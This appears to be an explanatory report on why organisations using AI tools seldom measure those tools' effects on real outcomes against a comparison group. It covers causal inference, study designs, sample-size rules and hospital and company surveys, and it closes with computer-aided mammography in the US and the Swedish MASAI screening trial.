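# Why deployers of AI systems rarely measure counterfactual effectiveness

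## Measuring an AI tool against what would have happened without it

Counterfactual effectiveness is the difference an AI tool makes to an outcome that matters, compared with what would have happened to the same people or places without it. The outcome might be deaths on a hospital ward, burglaries in a police district or the share of pupils who graduate. The deployer is the organisation that uses the tool, such as a hospital, police force, school or company. A company that develops AI is also a deployer when it runs its own system.

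Deployers usually know how often a tool's outputs are right and how much their staff use it, but they seldom know its counterfactual effectiveness. In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it a paradox that predictive systems are spreading through public life while the evidence that they improve social outcomes is "slim or inconsistent at best".

When an outcome is hard to track, deployers often record a proxy, an easily counted substitute such as time saved or alerts answered. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, give the example of health projects that measure how people engage with health messages because tracking their health is harder. A study can measure the effect on a proxy flawlessly and still produce what *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls "a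 credible answer to the wrong question".

### Two outcomes, one of them never seen

The usual way to make the idea exact goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1923, and Donald Rubin later extended it beyond experiments. Take one patient on a ward. Write Y(1) for the patient's outcome if the ward has the tool and Y(0) for the same patient's outcome if it does not. Let Y be 1 for a death and 0 for survival. Then Y(1) − Y(0) is −1 for a patient who lives because of the tool, +1 for a patient who dies because of it, and 0 for everybody else. Counterfactual effectiveness is the average of this difference over all the patients, which statisticians write as

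E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

Nobody can calculate that average directly. On any given day the ward either has the tool or lacks it, so the records show only one of the two outcomes for each patient. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. More data of the same kind do not solve it, because even a million records from wards with the tool would contain no values of Y(0). Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes from a comparison group without the tool, such as other patients, other wards or the same wards at an earlier date. The estimate is only as good as the resemblance between that group's outcomes and those the tool's users would have had without it.

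An average effect can also hide benefits and harms that cancel out. A tool that saves ten patients in a thousand but causes ten other deaths has an average effect of zero on mortality, the same as a tool that nobody uses.

### From output to decision to outcome

Raji and colleagues point out that giving a decision-maker a predicted risk of 80% cannot by itself improve anything, because the tool affects outcomes only through the decisions people make. The tool's output has to change a decision, and that decision has to change an outcome, so most of the effect can be lost between these steps.

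A tool can be right every time it flags a patient and still prevent few deaths. In a hypothetical example, a tool correctly flags 100 of 1,000 patients as being in danger, but nurses had already spotted 70 of them. Staff act on half of the other 30 flags, so treatment changes for 15 patients. If the treatment lowers their risk of death by four percentage points, the tool averts 0.6 deaths per 1,000 patients, which lowers overall mortality by 0.06 percentage points.

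Staff may ignore an AI tool's output. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large Swiss pilot in which researchers gave randomly selected employment caseworkers a tool that recommended the best programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so the quality of the recommendations hardly mattered.

Staff may also already know what the tool tells them. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a 30-month experiment with a pretrial risk score, a number meant to predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime if released. Software calculated the score in every case, but judges saw it only in cases chosen at random. Liu and colleagues report that showing the score had a negligible overall effect on judges' decisions and little effect on defendants' later behavior. In *Does AI help humans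 make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024) used the trial's data and found that the recommendations did not improve the accuracy of a judge's decisions to impose cash bail. One plausible reason, which the trial does not establish, is that a judge already has the criminal record on which the score is largely based. Replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, made the decisions less accurate, which is consistent with judges knowing things the score leaves out. Dane County does not look unusual. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI aids for judges and concluded that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

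Finally, a tool can fail because staff act on its output but the action does not help. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, tested an alert for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, at a hospital in Nanjing. The alert applied a fixed rule to blood results rather than machine learning, but like a learned model, it could affect patients only through what clinicians did. For a random half of the patients, the system texted clinicians a warning and general advice on care. Clinicians responded by changing treatment. Among the 2,208 patients analysed, 82.6% of the alert group received new intravenous fluids within two days, against 61.8% of the usual-care group, and exposure to a class of painkillers that can harm the kidneys fell by half. Yet kidney function over the following week was no better, and 38.2% of the alert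 group had died after 90 days, against 37.5% of the usual-care group, a difference well within chance.

How much a deployer can infer from a tool's accuracy therefore depends on what it already knows about the action the tool informs. Raji and colleagues borrow an example from economics, in which a forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella because everyone knows that umbrellas keep people dry. Few treatments, advising sessions or police patrols are as dependable. A tool that ranks people by risk can even direct help to the wrong people. Suppose treatment lowers one patient's risk of death from 60% to 59% and another's from 20% to 10%. A perfectly accurate risk score ranks the first patient higher, although the second would benefit ten times as much from treatment.

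### The trouble with before and after

The easiest comparison for deployers to make is with their own past outcomes. Suppose a group of hospitals with 100,000 ward patients a year installs a tool that warns of deterioration, and 2.0% of patients died in the year before but 1.8% in the year after. In a before-and-after comparison, which has no separate comparison group, the 200 fewer deaths are attributed to the tool.

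But the death rate on these wards was already falling. It was 2.8% three years before the tool's first year, then 2.4%, then 2.0%. If that trend had continued, the hospitals could have expected a rate of 1.6%, or 1,600 deaths, without the tool. They had 1,800. Despite the apparent improvement of 0.2 percentage points, the rate was 0.2 points above the trend, which amounts to 200 additional deaths. Wilder and Zhou use a graph of the same shape to warn against naive comparisons.

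The corrected figure also relies on an assumption, that the death rate would have kept falling by 0.4 points a year. At that pace it would soon reach zero, so the decline must slow at some point. If deaths had been falling by a constant percentage instead, the forecast would be 1.7%, and the loss would shrink to 0.1 points. A bad influenza winter in the tool's first year could explain the remaining 0.1 points. Attribution is the problem of working out how much of a change is due to the tool and how much is due to whatever else changed at the same time.

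Research on kidney alerts suggests that this problem occurs in practice. Li and colleagues counted ten earlier studies without randomisation, seven of which reported better outcomes for patients. The three earlier randomised trials were less encouraging, with hints of harm in some settings. The before-and-after study *Does acute kidney injury alerting improve patient outcomes?* reported significantly fewer deaths during admission after a hospital introduced alerts. In the Nanjing trial, slightly more patients died in hospital with alerts than without, though chance could again explain the difference. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found less worsening of the injury but no reduction in deaths. Differences between the alerts and between the hospitals may explain part of the disagreement.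 Still, one would expect this pattern if care for kidney patients was improving anyway and the studies without randomisation counted that improvement as an effect of the alerts.

### Study designs and what they assume

In a randomised trial, evaluators choose at random who gets the tool. With enough participants, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody recorded, so a difference in outcomes too large to be due to chance is caused by the tool. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* notes that this is easier to do with software than with, say, a new building, because the deployer controls who can log in. Evaluators can randomise who gets access or when they get it. They can also give everyone the tool and randomise who receives training or encouragement to use it, though this directly measures only the effect of the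 encouragement, and evaluators have to infer the effect of the tool.

Randomising by person works if treating one person doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, but often it does. A clinician who receives an alert about one patient may apply its advice to another whose alert the researchers withheld, and the difference between the groups then understates the effect. Many tools also allocate something scarce, such as places with a tutor, so one person's gain is another's loss. Liu and colleagues describe a digital health programme that did well in a pilot but failed in a larger trial because it had few staff and each additional patient delayed the service for the rest. In such cases Wilder and Zhou recommend randomising by group, so that whole schools, hospitals or service centres get the tool or go without. People within a group can then affect each other's outcomes, as long as one group's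 treatment doesn't affect another group. But such a trial needs many groups, and a deployer may consist of only one.

Trial results also may not carry over to a new setting or a new model. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a successful trial of a diagnostic tool supports the particular combination of model, clinicians and workflow tested, and that extending the result to another hospital takes further evidence. Rapid software changes add to the difficulty. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) considers a deployer that has run a trial of one model and then acquires a more accurate one. The deployer can conclude that the new model will do at least as well only if correct predictions never lead to worse outcomes than incorrect ones, and if staff respond to the new model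 much as they did to the old.

A staggered rollout suits a deployer that wants every site to have the tool eventually. Sites receive it in turn, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. If the order is random, the rollout is a randomised trial of when sites get the tool. The comparison relies on waiting sites not changing how they work in anticipation. If managers choose the order and the keenest sites go first, the comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the staff's enthusiasm.

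Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that got the tool. Suppose the hospital group above has sister hospitals without the tool, where ward deaths fell from 2.3% to 1.9% over the same two years. The change there is −0.4 points and the change with the tool is −0.2, so the estimated effect is −0.2 − (−0.4) = +0.2 points, again a loss. The two groups can start from different levels, but they must be on parallel trends, meaning that without the tool both would have changed by the same amount. Deployers can unknowingly make this assumption less plausible by giving the tool to their worst-performing sites first, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even if nothing is done.

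Researchers who have no comparison group can fall back on an interrupted time series, the method that produced the 1.6% forecast. They fit a trend to many measurements from before the launch, extend it, and compare it with what happened. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the launch, but other things often do change. After New Jersey made a risk score central to its bail decisions in 2017, far fewer people waited for trial in jail, but Liu and colleagues caution that such successes are hard to separate from the wider reforms around them.

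Many tools trigger an action at a cut-off score, and regression discontinuity uses that cut-off to estimate the action's effect. If staff receive an alert for every patient who scores 70 or more, then patients at 69 and 71 are nearly identical except that only those at 71 set off an alert. Comparing the two groups gives the effect of the alert, as long as nothing else changes at 70 and nobody can manipulate a score to move it across the cut-off. Liu and colleagues cite research on child welfare in which caseworkers manipulated a tool's inputs to get the result they wanted. The estimate also holds only near the cut-off, so it reveals little about a patient who scores 95. A deployer that has not stored its old scores cannot use this method.

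### How many people a study needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, offered a rule short enough to memorise. For an outcome that either happens or does not,

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²,

where n is the number of people in each group, p is the average rate of the outcome across the two groups, and d is the difference to detect. The 16 is a rounding of 2(1.96 + 0.84)², as Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* sets out. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring an effect where none exists, the 0.84 to 80% power, and the 2 reflects the noise in both groups.

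If an outcome happens to 11% of people without a tool and 9% with it, the average rate p is 10%, the difference d is 2 percentage points, and n is 16 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.02² = 3,600 per group, or 7,200 people in all. Because the formula divides by d², detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, or 14,400 per group.

Measuring effects on rare outcomes takes even larger samples. Telling a death rate of 1.8% from one of 2.0% takes about 75,000 patients per group. Detecting the effect of the leaky tool, which averted 0.6 deaths per 1,000 patients when 2% would otherwise have died, takes around 860,000 per group. Researchers can save some of that by running the tool on everyone and randomising only whether staff see its output when it raises a flag, much as the Nanjing and Dane County teams did. This excludes people the tool never flags, who add noise but no information. Randomising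 by cluster, such as by ward, increases the required sample because patients in the same cluster resemble one another. With m people per cluster and a correlation of ρ between them, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so wards of 100 patients with a correlation of 0.01 roughly double it.

These figures are rough and assume the conventional 5% significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.5% for new claims about AI, which raises the 3,600 to about 6,000.

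The same rule can be used in reverse to interpret a null result. The Nanjing trial had about 1,100 patients per group, and 38% of them died within 90 days. With those numbers, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in deaths only if the difference was about six percentage points or more. Li and colleagues had planned the trial's size around kidney function. Their result rules out a very large effect on 90-day deaths, but it is compatible with a reduction of two or three points, which any hospital would welcome.

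### Compared with what?

The size of an effect also depends on what the comparison group has in place of the tool. In a hypothetical hospital, the death rate is 2.4% on wards where nobody watches systematically for deterioration, 2.0% where nurses make their present rounds, 1.9% where nurses also add up a simple score from pulse and blood pressure, and 1.9% where the ward has an AI tool. The tool averts five deaths per 1,000 patients compared with no systematic monitoring, one compared with current practice, and none compared with the simple score. The hospital needs the comparison with current practice to decide whether to change what it does, and the comparison with the simple score to decide whether to pay for AI.

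Comparing an AI tool with doing nothing is usually the least relevant comparison, because few organisations would do nothing without it. Liu and colleagues adopt the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a model, which is typically to apply manual rules and prioritise certain categories of people. The UK guidance advises evaluators to document precisely what business as usual is before the tool arrives. Evaluators also need a baseline, which records the outcome before the tool is introduced or among people who don't have it. A deployer that has not collected a baseline by launch may be unable to reconstruct it later.

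Simple tools deserve more attention than they get. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Liu and colleagues describe, research teams used survey data on thousands of children and their families to predict outcomes such as eviction, a parent's layoff and school grades. Machine-learning models did about as well as a benchmark built on a few well-chosen variables. Wilder and Zhou want researchers to report such benchmarks routinely, because a small charity or public agency can maintain a one-variable rule but often not a complex model. Equally accurate tools may still differ in effect, because staff may trust one and ignore the other, but anyone proposing the more expensive tool should have to show that it works better.

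The comparison can also change during a study. People in the control group may use a chatbot on their own, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists such unsanctioned use among the threats to a trial. A company that tests an official assistant on half its staff may then be comparing it with whatever tools the other half already use. That may be the right comparison for deciding whether to buy the assistant, but it no longer estimates the difference between working with AI and working without it.

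## How many deployers measure outcomes at all

No survey has counted the deployers that compare outcomes with and without an AI tool. The closest figures come from US hospitals, most of which report checking their predictive models for accuracy, but these checks do not measure whether using the models changes outcomes. The evidence that deployers rarely measure counterfactual effectiveness is therefore indirect, and online businesses are a large exception.

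### What US hospitals report

The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals every year about their information technology. In 2023 it asked for the first time about evaluating predictive models, which estimate risks such as a fall on the ward or a missed appointment. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed the answers of 2,425 hospitals in *Health Affairs*. About 65% of the hospitals used such models, and of these, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*).

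Those two percentages refer to the 1,696 hospitals that used models, as MedTech Dive makes clear. Later work sometimes uses the larger number instead. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026), for instance, describes all 2,425 hospitals as users.

The wording of the question matters more. The AHA asked what share of a hospital's models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". For accuracy it gave the examples of sensitivity, the share of true cases a model catches, and specificity, the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone. For bias it gave the example of whether false alarms are equally common in different groups of patients. In 2024 it added "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring" without defining it. Hospitals could answer all, most, some, few, none or don't know. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital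 Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, published the results for both years, as percentages of the hospitals that used predictive models:

| Check on the hospital's own data | Most or all models, 2023 | At least a few models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 80% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 73% | 57% | 74% |
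| Post-implementation evaluation or monitoring | not asked | not asked | 58% | 79% |

The much-quoted 44% appears to count only hospitals that had checked most or all of their models for bias. Another 29% had checked some or a few. More hospitals therefore evaluated their models locally than the headlines suggested, and these evaluations became more thorough within a year. In 2024, 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger group had checked the accuracy of most or all of their models, compared with 41% of independent hospitals.

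Neither the accuracy check nor the bias check measures an effect on patients. A hospital that had verified every alert in the Nanjing kidney trial could have answered "all models" for accuracy, although the alerts did not improve its patients' kidney function. The third item, post-implementation monitoring, could mean watching for software faults, counting how often nurses open an alert, or running a randomised trial. The 79% therefore doesn't show whether most of these hospitals measure outcomes against a comparison group or none do.

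The answers are also self-reported, and Nong's team cautioned that hospitals may have overstated how much they evaluate, according to MedTech Dive. In 2024 between 15% and 21% of hospitals, depending on the check, answered "don't know". *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found in the same survey that 16.8% did not know who had developed their models, up from 1.0% a year earlier. Only about half of hospitals responded in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to correct for differences in size, ownership and location, but this can't correct for any hospitals that didn't respond because they had no evaluations to report.

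### Do hospitals that evaluate more adopt more slowly?

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the 2024 survey to study the spread of generative AI, such as software that drafts clinical notes. Of 2,174 hospitals, 31.5% already had a language model built into their patient record system and 24.7% planned to have one within a year. The researchers then compared adoption with how many of the three checks in the table each hospital applied to most or all of its predictive models. They did not measure how hospitals evaluated generative AI.

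Among hospitals that used predictive models, 40% of those with all three checks already used generative AI, compared with 61% of those with only one. After adjusting for hospital characteristics and excluding hospitals with no plans to start using generative AI in the coming year, Everson and colleagues found that those with all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely to have started using it.

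Hospitals with none of the three checks were even slower to adopt generative AI than those with all three. Only 28% were using it, and more than half had no plans to start within a year, compared with a fifth of hospitals with all three. Hospitals that evaluated heavily tended to adopt slightly later rather than avoid the technology, but the data come from a single year and cannot establish that evaluation caused the delay. A hospital's record-system supplier may matter more than its evaluation practices. After the same adjustments, customers of Epic, the largest seller of these systems in the United States, were 22 percentage points more likely than Oracle customers to be using generative AI or planning to within a year.

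Hospitals then adopted generative AI faster than they had planned. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025. That figure includes tools outside the patient record system, which the 2024 figure did not. Counting only tools built into the record system, the share rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The paper covers adoption, suppliers and uses but not evaluation, so it doesn't show whether hospitals' checks kept pace.

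### A finding from 25 executives

A survey of 25 executives is the source of a claim, circulated in August 2026, that over 90% of US health systems had deployed AI tools from outside suppliers but fewer than half had the infrastructure to test them. The research firm KLAS and the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a health system based in Pittsburgh, ran the survey. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* gives the sample size and reports that "fewer than half" means 11 of the 25. MedIndexer's *Hospitals Are All In on AI* (2026) repeated the claim without the sample size.

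Nobody has shown that the 25 were a random sample of health systems, and even if they were, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 63%. The organisation behind the report also has a stake in the result. *Validation and Trust* (2026), a page from UPMC's commercial arm, UPMC Enterprises, presents the findings together with UPMC's own platform for testing AI models.

Almost all of the executives (92%) said that their organisation evaluates outside tools before deployment, but the tests they described mainly check whether the software works and gets the right answer. Some ran test cases with the supplier. Others ran small pilots, tried the software in an isolated copy of their systems, or compared its output with a person's, for example by having both assign billing codes to the same record. A pilot could measure outcomes if it had a comparison group, but the published summaries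 do not mention one. The executives also did not broadly agree on which metrics show that an AI tool has succeeded.

### What experts find missing

Even if few hospitals measure the effects of their AI tools themselves, they may be able to rely on evidence from elsewhere, just as they prescribe drugs without repeating every trial. That depends on whether good evidence on outcomes exists for the tools they buy, and whether it carries over from one hospital to another.

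*AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025) came out of a meeting that the medical journal *JAMA* convened on how to evaluate and regulate AI in health care. It reports that the health effects of AI tools are "often not quantified" and that researchers have tested few of the tools in randomised trials. An alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may also have a different effect in an emergency department than on a ward, so a trial done elsewhere is a weaker substitute for local measurement than a trial of a pill would be.

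The amount of evidence depends on the kind of tool. Angus and colleagues find many published evaluations of tools that help clinicians diagnose or treat patients. They find little data on the health effects of the more than 350,000 health apps on the market, many of which include AI. Evaluations of note-taking software mostly record whether doctors and patients like it and how it changes doctors' work, which are proxies for its effect on patients' health. Hardly any evaluations measure the health effects of billing and scheduling software, although a tool that reschedules operations could delay urgent surgery.

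Even a large study can fail to show whether a tool improves outcomes. Angus and colleagues describe one in which researchers enrolled more than 400,000 people to find out whether smartwatch software could detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Because everyone was in a single group, the study could establish how well the software detects the condition but not whether using it prevents strokes.

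The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,200 AI tools as medical devices, but clearance does not necessarily require evidence of better outcomes, and many administrative tools are exempt from review. Most of the standards for responsible use that Angus and colleagues surveyed concern safety monitoring or compliance with procedures. The report also quotes Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, who does not believe any US health system can validate an AI algorithm in clinical care. His view is hard to reconcile with the 82% of hospitals that report checking accuracy, unless he means something very different by validating than the hospitals mean by checking.

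Angus went further when he presented the report, saying that the best-evaluated tools are the least adopted and the most adopted are the least evaluated, according to Medical Brief. This fits note-taking and billing software well. It fits medical imaging less well, because 90% of US health systems use some form of AI in imaging, and imaging accounts for most of the FDA's AI clearances.

Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan and Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto made a similar case in *Nature Medicine* in April 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, they argue that most research reports how algorithms perform on past or tightly controlled data, which does not establish that patients benefit. Their article supports the JAMA report but does not independently confirm it, because Wiens co-wrote both. Bielick and colleagues cite a count of 519 studies evaluating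 language models in health care, of which only 5% used real patient data. The other 95% could not have measured an effect on real patients.

This evidence comes from published research, which is an imperfect guide to what deployers do. A hospital may run a sound internal comparison and never publish it, and a published trial may be entirely the work of a university team, with no contribution from the hospital that hosted it. Reviews of predictive policing have the same limitation, since they count studies rather than police forces.

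### Companies and their profits

Company surveys come closer to measuring an outcome that matters to the deployer, but they rely on managers' judgement of what caused it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, and that share had not grown.

The 37% figure doesn't show how many companies AI has helped, or how many know whether it has. A manager who reports an effect may have seen profits rise after the company bought an AI tool, which is at best a before-and-after comparison. Those who report no effect may have measured carefully and found none, or may never have looked.

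A survey could establish how many deployers measure outcomes by also asking which outcome they recorded for each tool, who or what they compared it with, how they chose the comparison group, and whether they collected a baseline before launch. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a company that reports "tracking value" is running a randomised trial or counting log-ins.

### The exception online

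Large online platforms routinely randomise product changes. In an A/B test, software shows one version of a page or feature to a random group of users and another version to the rest, then compares what the two groups do. This is a randomised trial, and it costs little to run because the platform already records the results. Platforms also usually have enough users. In one day, a platform with ten million daily users could fill two groups of 860,000, the size needed to detect the small mortality effect in the earlier hospital example.

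A/B testing extends well beyond technology companies. Angus and colleagues note that many industries, including insurance, have built systems for rapid A/B testing of their business tools, while health systems rarely test their own operations this way. Some deployers therefore do measure outcomes, and some may run more randomised comparisons in a month than a hospital does in a decade.

These experiments can only measure effects on outcomes the company records. The easiest to collect are actions on its own site or app, such as clicks, purchases, minutes watched and return visits. If a shop wants to know whether an AI recommendation system increases sales, a test that counts purchases measures counterfactual effectiveness directly, but a purchase is at most a proxy for the customer being better off. A video service can learn within a week that a new algorithm makes people watch longer, but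 it cannot tell from its logs whether they slept worse or were glad of the extra hour. Many tests also compare a new algorithm with the previous one, so they measure whether the update helped, but not what users would have done with no algorithm at all.

US health insurers use AI to review doctors' requests for approval of treatment, and many physicians believe that this leads to more refusals and harms patients. An insurer could test whether AI increases refusals by sending a random half of requests through the AI system and the rest through its usual process. But Angus and colleagues found no studies of whether AI has changed refusal rates, though insurers may have run the comparison without publishing the results.

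## Computer-aided mammography in the United States and Sweden

Researchers have compared breast screening outcomes with and without AI software in very large groups of women. US radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, for more than a decade before the largest comparison found no benefit. In Sweden, researchers tested a newer system by randomising more than 100,000 women within the national screening programme.

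### How US clinics came to use the software

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) traces how computer-aided detection (CAD) spread. The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998, when the supporting evidence came from laboratory studies of how well it marked cancers on selected images. In 2001 radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Congress then required Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, to cover CAD, and from 2002 Medicare paid extra for mammograms read with it.

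*How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (Rao, Levin and colleagues, 2010) found from Medicare claims that radiologists used CAD on three-quarters of screening mammograms in 2008. The share was 39% in 2004, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds rapid growth in mammo CAD utilization*. Mun, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, attribute the growth to the extra payment, which Medicare introduced to ease a shortage of radiologists willing to read mammograms. The timing is consistent with this, but clinics were also replacing film with digital machines in these years, which made the software easier to use.

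Medicare paid about $7 per examination for CAD, and many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman's team estimated the total at more than $400 million a year.

### What Lehman and colleagues found

A single clinic could not have learned from its own records whether CAD was worth the money. If the software raised the number of cancers found by a fifth, from 4.1 to 4.9 per 1,000 women, the sample-size rule implies that detecting the gain reliably would take about 107,000 women screened with CAD and as many without. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would need about 21 years to reach that total.

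Lehman and colleagues instead pooled data from five regional mammography registries, with funding from the US National Cancer Institute. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 radiologists at 66 facilities read digital screening mammograms from 323,973 women, 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without it. The researchers linked these readings to tumour registries to identify both the cancers that radiologists had found and those they had missed. Doctors diagnosed 3,159 breast cancers within a year of screening.

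Radiologists caught 85.3% of the cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it. They correctly cleared 91.6% of women without cancer with CAD and 91.4% without it. They detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way.

The two-point gap in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, so it is not evidence that CAD made radiologists worse. After adjustment for differences between the women, the detection rate with CAD could plausibly have been anywhere from 16% lower to 15% higher than without it. That range excludes the 20% gain in the most optimistic earlier estimates.

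The study was not randomised, and the groups differed. For example, 83% of the mammograms read with CAD came from white women, against 49% of those read without it. The researchers adjusted for race, age, time since the last mammogram and other factors. They had no data on the radiologists' experience, so they also compared the mammograms that each of 107 radiologists had read with the software against those the same radiologist had read without it.

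These radiologists caught 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone. Although this compares radiologists with themselves, the women whose mammograms they read with and without CAD may have differed. A radiologist who used the software for the most difficult images would seem to do worse with it. Half of the 107 radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their readings, which left relatively few unaided readings for comparison. Lehman's team urged caution about this result and concluded only that insurers were paying more for CAD "with no established benefit to women".

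### Why laboratory accuracy did not carry over

Laboratory studies typically use sets of images in which cancer is common, but radiologists find it in about four of every 1,000 women screened in the US. Lehman and colleagues calculated that if CAD achieved the optimistic estimate of a 20% gain, it would help radiologists find one more cancer for every 1,000 women screened. It would also place between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks on the same women's mammograms. A radiologist has to dismiss nearly all of the marks to avoid sending many healthy women for biopsies, and can easily dismiss the useful one with the rest.

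The software can also do harm by failing to mark a growth. Lehman's team cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible growth abnormal if the software had not marked it.

CAD did change the kind of cancer radiologists found. With the software, they detected more ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never spread (1.2 cases per 1,000 examinations with CAD and 0.9 without). They did not detect more invasive cancers (2.9 per 1,000 with CAD and 3.0 without). A clinic that counted only ductal carcinoma in situ would have concluded that CAD worked.

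### What happened to the payment

Joshua Fenton, a family medicine researcher at the University of California, Davis, responded to the study by calling on Congress to end Medicare coverage of CAD. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, he also argued against broad investment in any new medical technology until large studies had proved that it works in practice.

Clinics stopped receiving a separate fee for CAD on January 1, 2017, although it was still covered. The insurer EmblemHealth (2016) told its doctors that the CAD billing codes would be dropped and that new mammography codes would include CAD. AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?* described the change as a simplification, made in an annual revision that also combined codes for other procedures, so it may have had little to do with the evidence against CAD.

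Several earlier studies had also found that CAD could make readings less accurate, but clinics kept using it. According to Radiology Business, 91.4% of digital mammography facilities used it in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. These figures end too early to show whether clinics gave up CAD once they could no longer charge extra for it.

### A trial inside the Swedish programme

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for screening every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Breast radiologists are in short supply there, so an AI system that safely replaced some of the second readings could be useful even if it found no additional cancers.

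The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested such a system, a commercial product called Transpara, at four sites in southwest Sweden. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were told to display only after examining the image themselves.

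Randomising women took little extra work. After each examination, the hospitals' image archive automatically assigned the mammogram to AI-supported reading or to the usual two radiologists. Women learned about the trial from their invitation and could opt out, and the ethics authority waived written consent. Of the 106,106 women who came between April 2021 and December 2022, only 172 declined, leaving 105,934 in the trial. Researchers identified cancers among them from the regional cancer registry and patient records. The software failed for 342 women. Radiologists read their mammograms in the usual way, but the researchers still counted these women in the AI group, so the results include the effect of such failures.

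| Outcome | AI-supported reading (53,043 women) | Two radiologists without AI (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The researchers began with an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises, to check whether it was safe to cut the number of readings. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers presented it as evidence that detection had not fallen. In 2025 Hernström and colleagues reported on all the women. AI had cut the number of readings by 44.2%, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without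 it, a 29% increase that is unlikely to be due to chance.

Screening programmes in other countries have reported similar gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a rise from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers detected per 1,000 screenings in Denmark, and rates of 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it in Germany. Neither study was randomised. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) found only three trials that either randomised women or had the same mammograms read with and without AI, and warned against averaging their results because the trials addressed different questions.

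Finding more cancers does not necessarily make women better off, because some tumours would never have caused symptoms and treating them only does harm. Most of the additional cancers in MASAI were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that AI caught dangerous tumours early. Detection of the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ also did not increase. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, which tends to grow most slowly.

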